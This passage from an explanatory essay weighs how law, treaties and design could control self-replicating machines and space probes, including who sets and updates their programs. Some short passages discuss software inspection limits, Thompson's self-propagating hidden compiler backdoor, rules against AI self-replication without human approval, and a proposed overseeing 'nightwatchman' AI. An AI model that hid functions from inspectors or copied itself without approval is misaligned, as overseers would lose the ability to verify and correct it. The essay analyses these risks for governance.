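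Adding safeguards helps if they fail independently. Three that each fail once in a thousand times would all fail together once in a billion. But a hijacker who can rewrite the program may be able to disable several at once, so this calculation does not apply to deliberate attacks. Jacobstein uses the term "inherently safe" more cautiously than Freitas and Merkle do. He says no technology is absolutely safe, and calls designs with layers of built-in controls inherently safe only in comparison with those that lack them.

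The definition also leaves out purpose. A lunar factory that took all its instructions from Earth and needed imported microchips could count as inherently safe even if it made missiles. Jacobstein thinks the main risk of molecular manufacturing is what people could make with it, including large quantities of cheap conventional weapons.

Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a test of how dangerous a machine is. It compares two imaginary factories that can make the same range of products. One makes tiny building blocks from acetylene and assembles them, while the other only assembles ready-made blocks. The second is much easier to turn into a replicator, because it does perhaps a tenth of the work. Yet a government that wanted to acquire the technology quickly would gain more from the first, which can't copy itself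 but can make its own blocks. This is a good argument about abuse but a less convincing one about accidents, because a replicator that can gather its own raw materials may grow exponentially and a single factory cannot.

By 2004 the Foresight Institute was recommending that molecular manufacturing use no self-replicating machines. Drexler and Phoenix had argued that factories full of specialised tools would be simpler and more efficient. That may be right on Earth, where people can build more factories, but on the Moon, doing without replicators would give up most of the savings that make them attractive.

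One objection to built-in limits is that a hijacker can rewrite any limit held in software, for example by changing a generation counter stored in memory. Freitas and Merkle answer that broadcast control and vitamins get their safety from physically separating the replicator from something it needs. Ellery's answer is to make the counter a physical tail.

Ellery's answer works better against accidents than against hijackers. The parent builds its offspring's tail, so anyone who controls the parent's instructions can make it build a longer one from the same kind of rings. A near-universal constructor can replace any safeguard made of parts it can build. A vitamin that only people on Earth can make is harder to get around, because the hijacker's instructions would have to include a way to manufacture it.

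### Defences against machines without limits

Freitas and Merkle accept that criminals or rogue states might build unsafe replicators anyway. They argue that every defence people have developed against harmful biological replicators has a mechanical counterpart that should work at least as well. They note that people have lived with self-replicating insects, bacteria and viruses for thousands of years, and have learned to use microbes to make cheese and insulin.

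This is weaker evidence than they suggest. Humanity has survived harmful organisms, but epidemics have killed enormous numbers of people, and most of those diseases had no designer who could study the defences and change the design. Jacobstein says molecular manufacturing systems could be easier to deactivate than natural bacteria, but that helps only if their makers design them that way. He concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

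A defence against a growing population of machines also has to start early. Suppose somebody lands a hostile version of NASA's lunar seed, and its factories double every working year. A force that could dismantle 100 factories a year would have to begin before there were 100 of them, less than seven working years after copying started. If it began later, the factories would multiply faster than the force could remove them. Freitas and Merkle expect nanotechnology to improve environmental monitoring, but say defenders will need to plan ahead to keep their advantage.

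Ellery cites an estimate that runaway replicators on Earth would raise the global temperature by at least 4°C within two years, which would be easy to detect. Defenders would need a much earlier warning. On the Moon, they could watch for new factories from orbit, but a replicator at an uninhabited star might multiply for centuries before anyone noticed.

A force that could stop hostile replicators would itself be dual-use. A country that built one would have machines able to find and dismantle another country's factories, and its neighbours could not tell from the hardware alone which factories it planned to target.

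## How law can control a technology whose uses differ only in software

Arms inspectors usually look for physical things, such as missiles, launchers or tanks of nerve agent. They would learn little by inspecting the power shop and the wrecking shop on the Moon this way, because the two shops have identical tools and factons. Even if the inspectors read both shops' memories and found only peaceful programs, either owner could install a different program as soon as they left.

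No treaty deals specifically with self-replicating machines, but governments have faced similar problems with germs, chemicals and nuclear explosives. They have tried banning the hostile purpose, banning the technology for every purpose, and permitting it under inspection.

### Banning the purpose

The same germ can be used to develop a vaccine or to make a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore bans germs and toxins according to the purpose they are held for, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. States may not make or keep them "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes (*Biological Weapons Convention*, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs). The later Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, under which a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that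 fit that purpose (text published by the OPCW, which administers the convention).

A rule based on purpose covers germs and chemicals discovered after diplomats wrote it. Applied to self-replicating machines, it would ban any machine held for a hostile mission but allow exploratory probes and lunar factories.

The test of types and quantities gives inspectors something to measure, since a few grams of a toxin may be for research but several tonnes are not. It would help much less with replicators, because the two lunar shops are the same type of machine and the quantity can grow without anyone buying or importing more. One 100-ton seed could become 1,024 factories after ten working years. A treaty would have to limit the number of factories the program allows, so inspectors would still have to examine the software.

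Both conventions also ban equipment designed for using the prohibited substances. A replicator treaty could likewise treat stored plans for weapons as weapons. A power shop that stored plans for building cutting vehicles would then be illegal before it built one. Its owner could evade this rule by keeping the plans elsewhere and transmitting them when needed.

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Even honest states can disagree about what the convention allows, because defensive research often requires the same work as weapons research. The same dispute would arise over machines for dismantling rogue replicators.

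The 1977 convention on environmental modification bans only hostile use. States may develop techniques for changing the Earth or outer space by manipulating natural processes, but may not use them to injure another party if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres, according to the notes in the Human Rights Library's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (1977). The pit that Freitas's FACTORY leaves would be at least 20 kilometres in radius and cover more than 1,250 square kilometres.

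That convention would still not cover most of the harm that replicators could do. Mining might not count as manipulating a natural process. A settler that wiped out microbes while terraforming a planet would not violate the convention, because its makers had no hostile aim and the treaty protects only the states that are party to it. A state could also build a thousand factories lawfully and violate the convention only when it ordered them to attack. The victim could then complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

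Few governments seem very interested in the convention. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* lists 78 parties, and fewer than ten were in favour when the Secretary-General asked whether to hold a third review conference.

### Banning the machine

American and Soviet engineers once hoped to dig canals and reservoirs with nuclear explosives. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would end such projects along with weapons tests, because its parties promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (NPT Briefing Book, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). A 1963 treaty had already banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. According to PNND, a network of legislators who support disarmament, it included peaceful explosions because they were hard to tell from military tests.

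This makes the inspectors' job much simpler, because they don't have to know what an explosion was for. Under the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), their sole purpose is to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place and, if possible, to gather evidence of who was responsible. They must arrive within six days of a request if at least 30 members of the treaty's Executive Council approve.

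Once the treaty is in force, a review conference may decide by consensus to permit peaceful explosions, but only through an amendment that would "preclude any military benefits". A replicator treaty could include a similar clause in case somebody later found a reliable way to guarantee a machine's purpose.

A ban on physical replicators would prevent accidents as well as attacks, and it would leave no peaceful machines to convert to hostile use. But it would mean giving up nearly everything people want from the technology, including cheap machinery on the Moon. If one state cheated, the others would have no growing industry of their own to respond with.

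The ban would also be harder to define. A nuclear explosion is a single event that seismometers can record, whereas closure is a matter of degree. A state could build a factory that makes all of its own parts except one fuse, then stockpile the fuses. Lawyers could set a maximum level of closure, but a low limit would also ban ordinary automated factories, and a high limit would allow machines that can almost replicate themselves.

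Thirty years after its adoption, the nuclear test-ban treaty is still not in force, because all 44 states on a fixed list must ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine have either never ratified it, including the United States and China, or withdrawn their ratification, as Russia did in 2023. Even so, there have been fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. A ban may therefore change behaviour without binding everyone. That is only moderately encouraging for replicators, because the main nuclear powers stopped testing after they had already learned a great deal from it, whereas nobody has yet built the machines that a replicator ban would forbid.

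### Permitting it under inspection

In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules that allowed peaceful nuclear explosions to continue, even though both accepted that there was "no essential distinction" between the technology of a peaceful device and that of a weapon (U.S. Department of State, *PNE Treaty*).

The negotiators classified explosions by location instead. An underground explosion at a declared weapons site counted as a weapons test, while one anywhere else had to have a peaceful application and came under the new treaty. Both kinds were limited to 150 kilotons. According to a briefing paper in *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, the two sides had looked for a way to allow larger peaceful explosions without military benefits and had not found one.

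Larger projects were subject to more intrusive inspection. Below 100 kilotons, the country carrying out the explosion only had to supply data. Between 100 and 150 kilotons, observers could attend if both sides agreed they were needed. If several explosions together exceeded 150 kilotons, observers had a right to measure each one. Above 500 kilotons, they could also install seismometers to detect an extra explosion hidden among the declared ones.

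A replicator treaty on this model might allow factories only at declared sites and cap their number regardless of their purpose. Owners would give notice before making each copy, and inspectors would gain more rights as the number of factories grew. The 1976 treaty required 180 days' notice before anyone put a charge of more than 35 kilotons in the ground. The owner of a lunar factory that takes a working year to copy itself could easily give that much notice.

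A cap on the number of factories would not restrict their purpose, but it would give neighbouring states more warning if the factories were reprogrammed. Suppose a state secretly reprograms its factories to make 10,000 tons of weapons, and each factory can produce 100 tons in a working year. Ten factories would need ten working years, which would give inspectors plenty of time to notice. With 1,024 factories, the job would take about five weeks of working time.

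Replicators would be harder to inspect than peaceful nuclear explosions in one important respect. A nuclear explosive destroys itself, so observers who have watched the explosion know that nobody can turn that device into a weapon. But someone could reprogram a replicator after the inspectors left. Inspectors would therefore need to stay permanently or leave monitoring instruments behind, which would be expensive on the Moon and impossible at another star.

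The 1976 treaty was the first under which the Soviet Union accepted on-site observers on its territory, but it offers little evidence that the system works. It came into force only in December 1990, according to FAS's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), and by then both countries had stopped carrying out peaceful explosions.

| | Ban the purpose | Ban the machine | Permit it under inspection |
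|---|---|---|---|
| Closest model | Biological and chemical weapons conventions | Test-ban treaty of 1996 | US–Soviet treaty of 1976 |
| What inspectors must establish | What the owner intends | Whether a replicator exists | Whether its number, site and program match the declaration |
| Peaceful replicators | Legal | Illegal | Legal up to a limit |
| Conversion by a software update | Illegal but hard to detect | Possible only if someone has already cheated | Detectable if inspection is continuous |
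| Main cost | Weak enforcement | Loss of the benefits of replication | Intrusion, delay and permanent staff |

Inspection combined with a cap looks like the best of these options for a factory on the Moon, where people can return and check. For an interstellar probe, a state would have to either trust the makers or stop the launch.

### Points of control

Any of these rules needs a stage at which officials can intervene. Parts that the machine cannot make are the easiest to police, because they are physical and somebody has to deliver them. A government could limit the size of a fleet of Borgue and Hein's asteroid probes by licensing and counting the sets of components that leave Earth, but this would not restrict what the probes did. Licensing chips would also burden many people who have no interest in replicators. Officials would do better to control a part with no other use, if designers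 could be persuaded or compelled to include one.

Governments could also restrict the *copying program*. Many replicators might use the same program, so regulators could examine a standard version thoroughly and approve no other. Keeping it secret would be difficult because it would be easy to copy, and a government could not recall it after a leak. Anyone who obtained the program would still need a first machine able to carry it out.

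The *mission program* contains the best evidence of purpose, but owners have legitimate reasons to hide it, since it might include trade secrets or the locations of valuable ore. The test-ban treaty allows a state under inspection to protect confidential information unrelated to the inspection's purpose. That exception would be hard to apply to a mission program, because inspectors looking for hostile instructions would need to see all of it.

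A treaty could control who may update a factory's software, for example by requiring the factory to accept a new program only if two rival governments have digitally signed it. Neither government could then convert the factory to another use on its own through the normal update process, and each would have a reason to read the programs the other proposed. Either government could also block an urgent repair by refusing to sign. Someone with physical access might replace the part that checks the signatures, so the factory would still need guards or seals.

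Launch is the last chance to inspect an interstellar probe's hardware. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space, but a launch licence covers only the first probe. If REPRO's FACTORY can send out nine more, they will leave from a place where no official can inspect them.

### What inspecting the software can prove

Regulators could approve a mission program and calculate its check value. Inspectors could then calculate the check value of the program in a factory's memory and compare the two values. If the values match, the programs are almost certainly identical. Nobody has to read the program again, so the method would work equally well for a thousand factories.

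The inspectors must read the factory's memory with their own equipment. If they rely on the factory's computer to report the value, it can be programmed to report the approved one while running something else. They must also establish that the factory has no other memory, which would be hard if it can build computers.

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular key approved the program and that nobody has altered it since. A factory that runs only signed programs would reject most hijackers' instructions. But as Bontchev acknowledged, a signature doesn't guarantee that a program is harmless. The owner of a near-universal constructor could also have it build a new computer that ignores signatures.

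Somebody therefore has to work out what the program does before approving it. Detailed plans for a missile might be easy to recognise, but a single conditional instruction about inhabited planets would be easy to miss in a description as long as REPRO's. In some cases the harmful part might be data rather than an instruction. For example, changing the list of targets could turn a program that dismantles worn-out solar panels into one that wrecks working ones.

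Mathematics also limits what inspectors can do. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a particular property. This applies to any replicator that can work as a general-purpose computer. But the proof rules out only a method that works on every program. Regulators could license only programs written so that inspectors can prove the properties that matter, for example that the machine never starts mining before its survey is complete.

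Such programs would probably have to be simple, and a simple program may work poorly in an unfamiliar planetary system. Trained AI models currently cannot meet the requirement, because nobody can read all of a model's goals from its weights.

Even a careful reading of a program's code may miss a hidden function. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a hidden change to a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The altered compiler added a secret way to log in whenever it translated the login program. It also copied the hidden change into any new compiler it translated, so an inspector could read the code of both programs and find nothing wrong. A self-replicating factory could pass on a hidden change in a similar way, since each factory builds or programs the computers of the next.

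These checks apply only at the time of inspection. If a program accepts new instructions, anyone who can send them could turn the machines to military use, so inspectors would have to examine the update system as carefully as the mission. They would also need to monitor what leaves the factory, because weapons take time to build and are harder to hide than a change to a machine's memory.

### Rules that already mention replication

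The Foresight Guidelines of 2000 distinguish the products of molecular manufacturing from the capability to develop it. In Freitas and Merkle's account, anyone should be able to have the products unless these threaten global security, but developers should share the capability only with responsible people who have agreed to the guidelines. Insurers could offer discounts to organisations that comply, and those that refuse should find it harder to get the technology. Misuse should carry legal liability and, where appropriate, criminal penalties.

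This works for a factory that stays under guard and sells medical devices or solar panels. It fails if the product is a general-purpose replicator, because the buyer can then make everything else. The guidelines are also voluntary. Their first corporate supporter was Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both Freitas and Merkle. Its chief executive wanted funding agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge from the researchers they paid.

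In 2000, an article in *Wired* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, drew attention to the danger of self-replicating machines. Many experts dismissed it as science fiction, according to the record of a US House of Representatives hearing. The House then passed a bill in 2003 that required a study of safe nanotechnology. The study was to cover self-replicating machines, their release into nature and the "distribution of molecular manufacturing development", among other subjects.

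The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) requires a study of "molecular self-assembly" and, in the next paragraph, another on responsible development, whose list begins with "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices". Freitas and Merkle were wrong to complain that the final law called only for the first study, which would mean that Congress had dropped the clause on self-replicating machines. That clause is still in the US Code, as govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* shows, and a 2017 amendment changed only the timetable of the reviews.

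Congress dropped the item on distribution, which was the most relevant to control because it concerned who should have the technology. This made little practical difference, since the law ordered only a one-time study and restricted nobody. Advocates of molecular manufacturing also doubted that their ideas would be taken seriously in the self-assembly study. Modzelewski, a supporter of the bill, agreed that they probably wouldn't be, and Nanotechnology Now quoted him dismissing Drexler's ideas as "futuristic sci-fi notions".

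Courts have dealt with self-replicating software under laws that do not mention replication. Robert Morris was convicted under an American law against unauthorised access to computers, and the appeals court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he intended any damage. Such a law avoids the problem of purpose because guilt depends on whether the computer's owner consented. Welchia's author could not have used the worm's helpful purpose as a defence against a charge of unauthorised access.

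At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed a more direct rule for AI. Under it, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule would restrict the capability whatever its purpose, much as the test ban does, but it has no legal force.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding but less strict. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves among possible "systemic risks". Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce such risks, though they may still build a model that can replicate. Companies have also made their own commitments. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI listed autonomous replication as a subject for further research, without the formal capability thresholds it had set for biological and cyber risks.

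The EU's duties and the companies' commitments apply to developers, who lose much of their control over a model once they publish its weights. Someone who used a published model to send copies into other people's computers would break the same kind of law that Morris broke, but convicting that person would not remove the copies.

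## Who decides the first program

Punishing whoever released a harmful replicator does nothing about its copies, so the most important decision comes before the first machine starts.

Operators of ordinary spacecraft get many chances to correct their mistakes. Hein and Baxter point out that today's probes wait for orders from mission control when something unexpected happens. A probe at another star would have to wait years for them.

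Ordinary space programmes end when people stop supporting them. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who chaired working groups on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, argues that no technological programme continues indefinitely, and mentions the abandoned Apollo flights to the Moon. But Apollo needed a new budget every year, whereas a self-replicating probe needs only one decision to launch it, and its descendants could carry on after its makers had changed their minds or died out. REPRO's descendants would take roughly 17 million years to cross the galaxy, more than fifty times as long as our species has existed.

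The makers could still send corrections, because radio travels much faster than the probes spread. After 10,000 years, the leading edge of REPRO's descendants would be about 57 light years from home. A report of a fault there would take 57 years to reach home and the correction would take about as long to reach the probes, so the fault would last little more than a century. At 1,000 light years, the exchange would take 2,000 years, enough for about two more generations of faulty probes. A correction also works only if someone at home sends it and the probe accepts it, and the first program determines whose corrections a probe accepts.

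### Launch, mission, updates and shutdown

Controlling a replicator involves four powers that different authorities could hold: licensing the launch, approving the mission program, sending later updates, and ordering the machines to stop.

Over a long mission, the power to update a probe's program matters more than the power to approve the original, because an update can replace the original, and the first approval would then cover very little of what the probe eventually did. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) quotes Hein and Baxter's suggestion that people at home could transmit improved AI to a probe after launch. An AI agent might also travel from probe to probe at the speed of light.

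Updates sent from different places can also conflict. Suppose Earth and a colony 20 light years away send different updates in the same year, and each probe runs the latest one it receives. Probes near Earth receive Earth's update first and the colony's 20 years later, so they end up with the colony's program, while probes near the colony end up with Earth's. To prevent this, the makers would have to rank the senders in advance.

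The power to shut the probes down is safer to share, since the worst its holder can do is end the mission. But the shutdown order has to work on every probe. If a fault stopped it from working on a few, those few would keep copying themselves after the rest had shut down.

### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

More than 110 states, including all the major space powers, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The United Nations (2002) published its text together with four later agreements on space. Six of its articles bear most directly on a replicator:

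- *Article I.* All states may freely explore and use space, and must do so for the benefit of all countries.
- *Article II.* No state may appropriate a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way.
- *Article IV.* States may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space. They may use celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, without military bases or weapons tests.
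- *Article VI.* States are responsible for what their companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise it.
- *Article VII.* A state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility is liable for damage the object does to other states or their citizens.
- *Article IX.* States must avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies, and must consult others before an activity that could seriously interfere with theirs.

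Article I of the Outer Space Treaty calls space "the province of all mankind", but a state doesn't need anyone's permission to launch a replicator. If it expects harmful interference with other states' activities, it must consult them, though they can't veto the launch.

The rules on weapons leave large gaps. Article IV expressly allows any equipment necessary for peaceful exploration, which would cover a factory that could also make missiles. IDSA (2025), an Indian defence research institute, notes that the treaty's prohibitions do not apply to weapons in transit. An interstellar probe aimed at a planet would be in transit until it hit the planet. The treaty also does not define "weapon of mass destruction", so lawyers could argue over whether a fast, unarmed probe is one.

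Any state can leave the treaty with one year's notice, while a single REPRO cycle lasts about 1,050 years.

### A company that mines asteroids

Suppose an American company launches one self-replicating miner from Florida. The miner builds copies of itself from asteroid metal, and after ten doublings there are 1,024 miners. One from the ninth generation collides with a European research probe. Others use up a small asteroid that Indian scientists had planned to study.

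The law is fairly clear about the original miner. The United States must authorise and supervise it, and is liable for the damage it does. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage its object causes on the Earth's surface, even if nobody was careless. For damage to another spacecraft in space, the state must pay only if it was at fault.

The agreements are harder to apply to the ninth-generation miner, because both make states liable for objects launched into space and for their component parts. American lawyers could say that nobody launched this miner into space, since another miner built it there. European lawyers could answer that Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, which deals with ownership, includes objects "constructed on a celestial body" among the objects launched into space. The diplomats who wrote that phrase in the 1960s were probably thinking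 of bases assembled from parts brought from Earth. The Europeans could also rely on Article VI, which makes the United States responsible for its companies' activities in space whatever machines they use. That is probably their best argument, but Article VI does not impose the automatic duty to pay that applies to damage on the ground.

Incomplete closure, meaning that the miners could not make all their own parts, would help the Europeans. If each miner needed a computer from Earth, every descendant would contain a part that somebody had launched. This link to the launching state would weaken as the miners became able to make more of their own parts.

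Even if a descendant counted as an American space object, the Europeans would have to prove fault. If a copying error several generations after launch caused the collision, they would have to show that the company should have prevented it.

The Indian scientists would have almost no claim. The Liability Convention covers harm to people and property, and nobody owns the asteroid. India could have requested consultations under Article IX, but it could not have stopped the mining.

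A 2015 American law allows companies to mine in space. Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty* reports that other countries, including Luxembourg and Japan, have taken up similar legislation, and that such claims remain controversial. Defenders of these laws usually distinguish between owning extracted ore and owning the asteroid, but that distinction means little when self-replicating mining machines turn the whole asteroid into copies of themselves.

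The Moon Agreement of 1979 would fill some of these gaps. It applies throughout the solar system and requires states to report every year whether the purpose of a station has changed. This is the closest thing in space law to a rule about reprogramming. Its parties also promised to set up an international regime for mining once mining was about to become feasible. The United States, Russia and China have not joined.

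### Five possible authorities

The law assigns the first decision mainly to the state that licenses the launch. Others could make it instead, and there is a serious argument for each candidate.

The *builder* understands the machine best and can correct a fault fastest. But several builders may have the same technology, and the least cautious of them decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. If twenty companies could each launch a dangerous program, and each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a safe one, the chance that at least one would launch it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

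A *licensing state* already has a legal duty to supervise its companies, and it has courts and police to do so. But it answers to its own citizens, while the machines could also affect people in other countries and people not yet born. It may also want its own industry to beat foreign competitors.

A *group of states with joint keys* could extend the shared signatures suggested for factory updates to the first program, so that no member could install a hostile mission alone. Each extra keyholder makes a blocked repair more likely. If five states must all agree, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing an urgent correction, the correction fails about 23% of the time. Requiring only three signatures would cut that to about 0.1%, but three governments could then impose a mission on the other two. Keyholders may also cease to exist. The Soviet Union, one of three governments named in the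 Outer Space Treaty to keep its official records, dissolved 24 years after the treaty was signed.

A *world body* would have the best claim to speak for everyone the machines might affect. It would probably be slow, and it would depend on powerful members to enforce its decisions. The poor support for the Moon Agreement suggests those members would be reluctant to give such a body real authority over space resources.

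The remaining option is a moratorium on launches, so that nobody decides yet. Michaud asks designers above all not to let their probes reproduce. A moratorium keeps the other options open and loses little time, since a century is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the time REPRO's descendants would need to cross the galaxy. One of Michaud's readers objected that a human colony is also a kind of self-reproducing machine, so a ban on replicating probes would not prevent the same expansion by people. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* objects on more practical grounds that long delays may require more international agreement than is feasible, and suggests settling the rules for property and weapons in advance instead.

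| Who decides | Who could enforce the decision | What happens if a rival may launch first |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Only the builder | Every builder has a reason to hurry |
| The licensing state | Its courts and police, within its own territory | The state may relax its rules, or companies may move abroad |
| States with joint keys | The keyholders, against one another | A state outside the group can launch without a key |
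| A world body | Member states with rockets | The outcome depends on whether those members will stop the rival |
| Nobody, under a moratorium | States that control most launches | Those who obeyed lose the most |

A head start could grow into a large lead. If factories double every working year, a state that lands its first factory five years after its rival would face 32 factories. *Space races settling the universe fast* concludes that when two human groups race to settle the universe and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources completely pre-empts the other. A much weaker group would gain little by racing, but two groups of similar strength would both have reason to hurry.

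One country may soon be strong enough to enforce a moratorium alone. In a podcast from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also ask whether the United States could use that lead to lock rivals out of space, and how the rivals might fight back. An American moratorium might work, but the United States would be free to decide when it ended and whose program flew first.

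For interstellar probes, a moratorium has the strongest case at present. Nobody is close to being able to launch one, which weakens the usual objection that a rival will launch first. Asteroid miners may come sooner and would be easier to reach after launch, so a national licence with joint control of updates seems more realistic for them.

### The dispute over messages to other civilisations

Astronomers have already argued over who may act on humanity's behalf towards the rest of the galaxy. In 1974 a team used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a short message towards a distant star cluster. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that it might attract hostile attention. In 2015 a group of scientists and technologists, including Elon Musk, called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. In 2017 METI International and its partners sent some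 anyway, towards a star about 12 light years away.

Supporters of sending messages say that Earth's radio and radar signals have already revealed our presence to any civilisation advanced enough to harm us, and that if everyone only listens, nobody will ever hear anything. Opponents reply that a few enthusiasts have no right to take a risk for everybody else. Researchers who search for signals have voluntary principles that call for international consultation before anyone *replies* to one, but these do not bind the senders of a first message.

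After half a century, no authority controls radio messages to extraterrestrials, so whoever is most willing to send one decides. Governments would probably pay more attention to replicators, because building them requires a large industrial project rather than a few hours on a transmitter. The stakes are also higher with replicators, because they can damage a planet whose inhabitants have no radio, while a message can do harm only if somebody receives it and reacts badly.

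Michaud asks whether a probe should signal to the planets it observes. He cites an argument by Stephen Dole and Isaac Asimov that explorers should study another civilisation for a long time, then either make contact or leave without revealing themselves. If a probe that signals could copy itself, people on Earth would have one opportunity to object, before the launch, and its descendants might then make contact at thousands of stars.

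### Locking in values

The choice of authority matters more if later generations cannot easily undo its decision. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that they might not be able to. Human institutions change partly because their members die and the next generation reads the founding documents differently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans at nearly all intellectual work. An institution run by AGI could store its values digitally, correct any errors, and consult preserved copies of the original AI about what the values meant. Finnveden and colleagues concluded that such an institution could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

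They imagined that most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to create the institution and had given it the means to defend itself. That condition is hard to meet on Earth. A replicator at an empty star could need much less, since nobody would be there to oppose it.

According to the summary in Forethought's *Our research*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, forcing people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. One of their examples is a race to grab resources in space. They also argue that people cannot always leave these problems to future AI systems. That is plausible for a launch, because even excellent advice is of little use once a rival's probes have left.

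In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. A temporary arrangement would suit a factory on the Moon, where officials could return when it expired. For an interstellar probe, the makers would have to write the expiry into the program.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a much stronger safeguard. It argues that punishment would come too late, since neighbouring galaxies might not learn of a conquest for millions of years. Instead, every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, that remained more powerful than anyone in the new colony. It would stop the colonists from seizing other people's stars, causing suffering on an astronomical scale or, if physics allows it, destroying the universe. It would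 also stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

The nightwatchman would in effect be a third program that replicates along with the copying program and the mission program and can overrule both. The proposal acknowledges that this would be a form of lock-in. The nightwatchman's rules could prevent moral progress if they were too broad, and someone could rewrite them for bad ends if they were too easy to change.

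Identical nightwatchmen would also share any design fault. If each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, using one design leaves a 1% chance that every colony is unprotected. Using ten designs makes that chance negligible, but raises the chance that at least one group of colonies is unprotected to nearly 10%. Ten designs would therefore be worse than one if a single rogue colony could destroy everyone.

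Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless builders could guarantee that the AI would enforce only its narrow rules, which nobody can do for today's trained models. The scheme also does nothing about a rival who launches a probe without a nightwatchman, so somebody on Earth would still have to control the first launches.

### Fixed and revisable missions

If the mission were fixed, inspectors would know what they were approving, and nobody could use an update to turn a peaceful probe into a weapon. But the makers' moral errors would last as long as the machines. Europeans programming a settlement probe in 1700 might well have told it to permit slavery. To avoid locking in such errors, makers could let later generations revise the mission.

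A revisable mission could correct such errors, but somebody would have to decide which revisions were legitimate. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen might accept a new prohibition if everyone voted for it. If the colonies were 1,000 light years from where officials counted the votes, collecting them would take 1,000 years and announcing the result another 1,000, and by then the colonists might want something different.

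The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* notes that authority once moved only as fast as a messenger could travel. Empires often dealt with this by giving the governors of distant territories wide discretion, and some governors rebelled. Descendant machines free to revise their mission would have similar discretion, and those at different stars could end up with incompatible missions.

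The makers could compromise by fixing a few prohibitions, such as the rule against harming inhabited planets, and leaving the rest of the program open to change. They could also make it easier to add restrictions than to remove them. A hijacker might then stop the probes from doing useful work but would find it harder to make them attack anyone. But a prohibition can itself be a mistake. A strict ban on approaching inhabited planets, for example, would prevent a probe from helping the inhabitants in a disaster.

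Another compromise is to adapt the replication signal in the Foresight guidelines so that home renews its permission at regular intervals instead of waiting for each probe to ask. This could work at any distance. If home sent a signal every century, a probe 1,000 light years away would still receive one every century, although each would be 1,000 years old. If the signals stopped, the nearest probes would stop copying themselves within a century or so, while those 1,000 light years away would continue for about another thousand years. The rule would therefore suit makers who wanted replication to end if they went extinct, but not those who hoped that their probes would outlive them.
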